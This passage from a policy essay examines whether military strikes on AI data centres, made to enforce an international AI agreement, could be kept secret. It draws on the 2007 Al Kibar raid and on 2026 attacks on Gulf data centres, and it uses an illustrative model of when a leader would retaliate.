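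Pictures from the ground are harder to control. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. Donald Trump denied American involvement. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how journalists used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile was probably responsible. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion. Fewer people would be near a remote data centre to film a strike, but one clear video of the missile might be enough to identify the attacker.

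Electricity records could also reveal the loss. Grid operators would presumably notice if 130 megawatts of demand disappeared in a few minutes, though a government could order its own utility to say nothing. A site with its own generator would leave no such record. Data centres in use also tend to stay at a steady temperature all day, so a foreign intelligence service already watching a site with infrared satellites would probably see it cool down.

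Staff may be the hardest witnesses to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign an agreement only when fear of AI is widespread, and they think whistleblowers would be likely then. An agreement that gave a leader a violation to hide could therefore also make his employees more willing to expose it.

Even so, people can know that a building has burned without knowing what was inside. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that it is sometimes secret which companies rent computing at a site. A government could hide its project in a commercial data centre, and the public would not know what an attack there had destroyed, much as at Al Kibar.

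### Deaths and the size of the attack

An AI project's researchers work away from its data centre and outnumber the staff needed there at night, so an attacker could probably keep deaths low by choosing a remote site and striking late. The attacker might not need to bomb the server halls, because cooling units and generators often stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said that destroying some of the chillers can take a data centre "fully offline".

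An attack on the chillers would be easier to pass off as an equipment failure, but it would spare most of the chips, and the owner could replace the cooling equipment or move the chips elsewhere. The attacker would have to choose between a small attack that the target can ignore and a larger one that does lasting damage. Israel had a simpler choice at Al Kibar, because its smaller plan was enough to destroy the reactor.

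### Companies, insurers and allied governments

Amazon's behaviour in 2026 somewhat supports the idea that a company would cooperate with official silence. It declined to comment on Iran's claim to have deliberately targeted the Bahrain site in March and, like Bahrain and the United States, did not confirm the July attack. All three kept quiet even though Iran was boasting, perhaps because publicity would have frightened investors and pleased Iran.

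But Amazon could keep quiet only about some things. In September it had to tell customers that it could not restore resources and data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Investors would also want an explanation if a company lost billions of dollars' worth of chips. Insurers would investigate the cause before paying, especially if the policy excluded acts of war. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that premiums for data centres are rising sharply and that some insurers no longer want certain risks. It is hard to imagine insurers keeping a new attack from their clients for long.

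Most of these people would not be involved if the target were a state facility with no commercial owner, but foreign governments could still expose the strike. In 2007 Washington and, reportedly, Moscow both favoured a quiet response, but a strike on an AI project could draw in governments with opposite interests. If the United States bombed a project in a third country, China might publish its satellite images just to embarrass Washington, and the United States might do the same to China. This is a guess, but both countries would have the means.

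### Whether one strike would be enough

Syria could not replace its reactor without another North Korean project, but an AI developer can copy its most valuable product, the model weights, to another building before an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can also rebuild data centres or move training to other facilities. An attacker that expects this has to plan more strikes, which gives the target a stronger reason to hit back if it expects them.

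The problem is worse for a known company in a major power because there are so many targets. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient, partly to discourage attacks. A single strike would achieve less against a more resilient industry.

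The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Gulf. Six months after the first attacks, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's damaged data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline. Amazon is one of the world's richest companies, though it had little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone. It also failed to restore data held in only one place, which shows that destroying a building can destroy information for good. A secret project might keep few copies of its weights because each copy gives spies another chance to steal them.

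The best time to strike would probably be during training. A run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take 100,000 H100s about 117 days. A strike halfway through could destroy the chips and perhaps 58 days of work. But engineers save partly trained versions, and a version stored elsewhere would let them resume if they could find more chips. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so the attacker would face a deadline somewhat like the start-up of Al Kibar, but with no sign as visible as a pump house that it was approaching.

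A single strike would be more effective if an agreement controlled chip sales, because a small state that had taken years to smuggle in 10,000 chips might be unable to replace them.

### Other reasons to avoid a war

A weak state has the same reasons to avoid fighting a strong one whether it loses a reactor or a data centre. But a leader who believed superintelligence would decide his country's future might see an attack on a data centre as the start of its defeat, particularly if the attacker was still running its own AI programme.

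Nuclear weapons would make a major power cautious after a strike, but not necessarily silent. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, but he warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack could look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

### Two imaginary strikes

The earlier formula can be used to compare a strike on a hidden state facility with one on a company's campus. A leader absorbs the strike if *p* × *A* < *C* + *E*, where *p* is the probability that the people whose opinion matters to him learn that the enemy hit something important. All the values below are invented.

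Suppose a fairly weak state has put 10,000 H100s in a remote desert building with its own generator, violating an agreement it signed. A stronger state bombs the building at night and kills a few technicians. Few people know what the building was for, so *p* stays at 0.4 if the attacker is silent, but would rise to 0.95 if the attacker claimed the strike openly and presented evidence. Exposure would bring sanctions on the weaker state and cut off its legal supply of chips.

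Now suppose the target is a famous company's campus in a nuclear-armed major power. The company built it legally, thousands of people work there, and customers notice the outage within an hour. Silence can lower *p* only from 1 to 0.98. The public would demand a response, so *A* is higher, but fighting another major power would also be much more damaging.

| | Remote state facility | Company campus |
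|---|---|---|
| Audience cost, *A* | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of fighting, *C* | 5 | 12 |
| Cost of exposure, *E* | 3 | 0 |
| *p* if the attacker is silent | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| *p* if the attacker claims the strike | 0.95 | 1 |
| Cost of doing nothing after silence | 4 | 14.7 |
| Cost of doing nothing after a claim | 9.5 | 15 |
| Cost of retaliating, *C* + *E* | 8 | 12 |
| Response to silence | Absorbs | Retaliates |
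| Response to a claim | Retaliates | Retaliates |

The exact responses depend on invented numbers, but the difference between the cases mostly does not. Silence changes the leader's decision only if his loss from retaliating falls between his loss from doing nothing with silence and his loss from doing nothing without it. That range is 4 to 9.5 for the state facility but only 14.7 to 15 for the campus. After a strike on the campus, a leader who would lose 20 by retaliating absorbs the strike with or without silence, and one who would lose 10 retaliates in both cases.

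The state facility resembles Al Kibar because its owner has a breach to hide and can lie about the building. The agreement matters even more if retaliation might prevent a second raid. Suppose the leader values that benefit at 2. With the agreement, he loses 6 on net by retaliating and 4 by doing nothing, so he still absorbs the strike. Without the agreement, *E* disappears, his net loss from retaliating falls to 3, and he retaliates even though the attacker has said nothing.

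The desert case could also end in retaliation with the agreement in place, because the leader's loss from doing nothing would exceed 8 if a defecting engineer and a clear satellite picture raised *p* above 0.8.

Silence might also help the campus's owner by making the attack less insulting. If that reduced *A* by a tenth, the loss from doing nothing would be about 13.2, which is still more than 12. Real deniability would reduce the loss more. Delaney mentions secretly hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage a site's grid connection. If investigators mistook such sabotage for ordinary crime, *p* might fall to 0.3 and the loss from doing nothing to 4.5. But the attacker would then depend on the target not knowing who had attacked it, whereas in 2007 Syria knew Israel was responsible and Israel's silence may have worked anyway.

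A major power could also make an obvious limited reply by hitting one of the attacker's data centres. Goldman reports that the United States did this to Iran after Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf. If everyone accepted the reply as final, it might end the exchange, as Iran's salvo at Al Udeid did in June 2025. But Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again in July 2026, so hitting a data centre in return for an attack on one does not reliably stop further attacks.

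### What silence would cost an agreement

If the members of an AI agreement bombed a state's hidden AI facility and said nothing, and the target did not retaliate, the immediate danger of war would pass. But the agreement would lose much of the benefit of enforcing its rules.

If the attackers stayed silent, other violators might not learn that anyone had been caught. Governments with good intelligence services would probably work it out, as Iran presumably did after Al Kibar, but a smaller state or a company might read only about an industrial fire. Even a government that recognized the attack would have to guess which activity had provoked it. The attackers might have to use force again, against someone whom a public explanation would have deterred.

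Silence would also leave the members without a legal case, as it left Israel in 2007, so they could not later cite the attack as an accepted way to enforce the agreement. If nobody admitted the attack, a reviewing body such as the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could not easily ask whether it was necessary or whether the attacker had tried gentler measures first.

Silence after a strike on an AI project would hinder inspectors sooner than it did in Syria. Syria needed weeks to clear Al Kibar, and its uranium then went uncounted for almost nineteen years. AI hardware is easier to move than a ruined reactor. A few lorries could carry away thousands of surviving chips, and someone could copy the weights onto a portable drive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that well-hidden data centres with strong security would be hard to find with the usual search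 methods. If the attackers withheld what they knew about the first site, inspectors would have little help finding a second.

The attackers' citizens would be unable to judge the decision to strike. If a government bombed a weather-forecasting centre by mistake and the target also kept quiet, nobody outside would discover the error. In the Minab case, officials initially denied responsibility or said they were still investigating, and outsiders could challenge them only because they had videos and satellite images. Two governments that wanted secrecy could remove much of that evidence, or at least delay its release until the decision-makers had left office.

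A silent attack could also lead the target to blame the wrong state. This danger is fairly small after an air raid, because aircraft and missiles leave tracks and debris, but it is greater after a cyberattack or sabotage by hired criminals. Several rivals might want to stop the same AI project, and the target might blame the one it already disliked most. Even an air raid can confuse people for a day or so, as when Amman Radio attributed the 1981 attack on Osirak to Israel and Iran together.

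### Telling a few governments

An attacker could reduce some of these problems by disclosing the strike privately. It could tell the target who had attacked, what the attack was meant to stop, and how to avoid another. That would keep the target from blaming someone else and might reassure it that no invasion was coming. The attacker could also show its evidence to the other leading members of the agreement and warn suspected violators one at a time.

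Al Kibar shows that a government can tell others about a strike privately while staying silent in public. Olmert told Bush and later Erdogan about the raid, and Washington briefed a few members of Congress, without pushing Assad into war. But most of those people had their own reasons to keep quiet, and the members of a large AI agreement might not share those reasons.

A private message could backfire if the target wanted publicity. Iran reported the 2024 attack in Damascus to the UN the same day, and would surely have published a written Israeli admission if it had received one. The target could still repeat an oral message sent through a third country. Telling the target's leader might also increase the pressure on him from colleagues who had been unsure whether the fire was an accident.

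Private disclosure can correct mistaken blame and let a few governments check the evidence. It does little for public accountability, since citizens still know nothing about the strike, and it creates no legal precedent that other states can accept or reject. It might help inspectors if they received the evidence quickly and could demand access without saying who had bombed the site.

### Keeping quiet first and disclosing later

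The attacker could instead stay silent during the most dangerous period and explain itself afterwards. American officials disclosed the strike on Al Kibar after seven months, and Israel acknowledged it after more than ten years. Syria did not retaliate either time.

Disclosure would raise *p* to 1 and remove *E* for the desert facility, as the American briefing did for Assad. The leader would then stay quiet only if *A* had fallen from 10 to less than 5. A few months might be enough, but the attacker could not measure *A* before speaking, so it would have to judge when to speak, as American officials did in April 2008.

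Seven months would be a long wait for an AI agreement, because the target could use the time to rebuild elsewhere or pass its weights to another group. The American disclosure suggests a partial solution. The United States gave the IAEA evidence about the reactor, while the White House statement still named no attacker. Members of an AI agreement could likewise give inspectors the evidence within days and postpone any public acknowledgment of the strike.

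This would do more to help the attacker stay silent than to help the target keep its secret. If inspectors arrived at the desert site and asked about missing chips, its owner would know that his denial might soon fail. He might still cooperate if the inspectors kept their findings confidential and the agreement let him correct the breach without public punishment. A leader who thought exposure was inevitable could decide that he had less to lose by retaliating.

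The members could also agree beforehand to publish an explanation by a fixed deadline, perhaps 90 days after a strike. That would make it harder for a government to hide a mistake forever, but the target would know that its zone of denial was temporary. A temporary zone might be enough if the pressure to retaliate is greatest in the first few days. We can't tell from Al Kibar whether 90 days would have worked, because nobody published the evidence that early.

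Acknowledging a strike on an AI project as late as Israel acknowledged its own would do little for enforcement. Inspectors could not take samples at the suspected sites in Syria until six years after Israel's acknowledgment.
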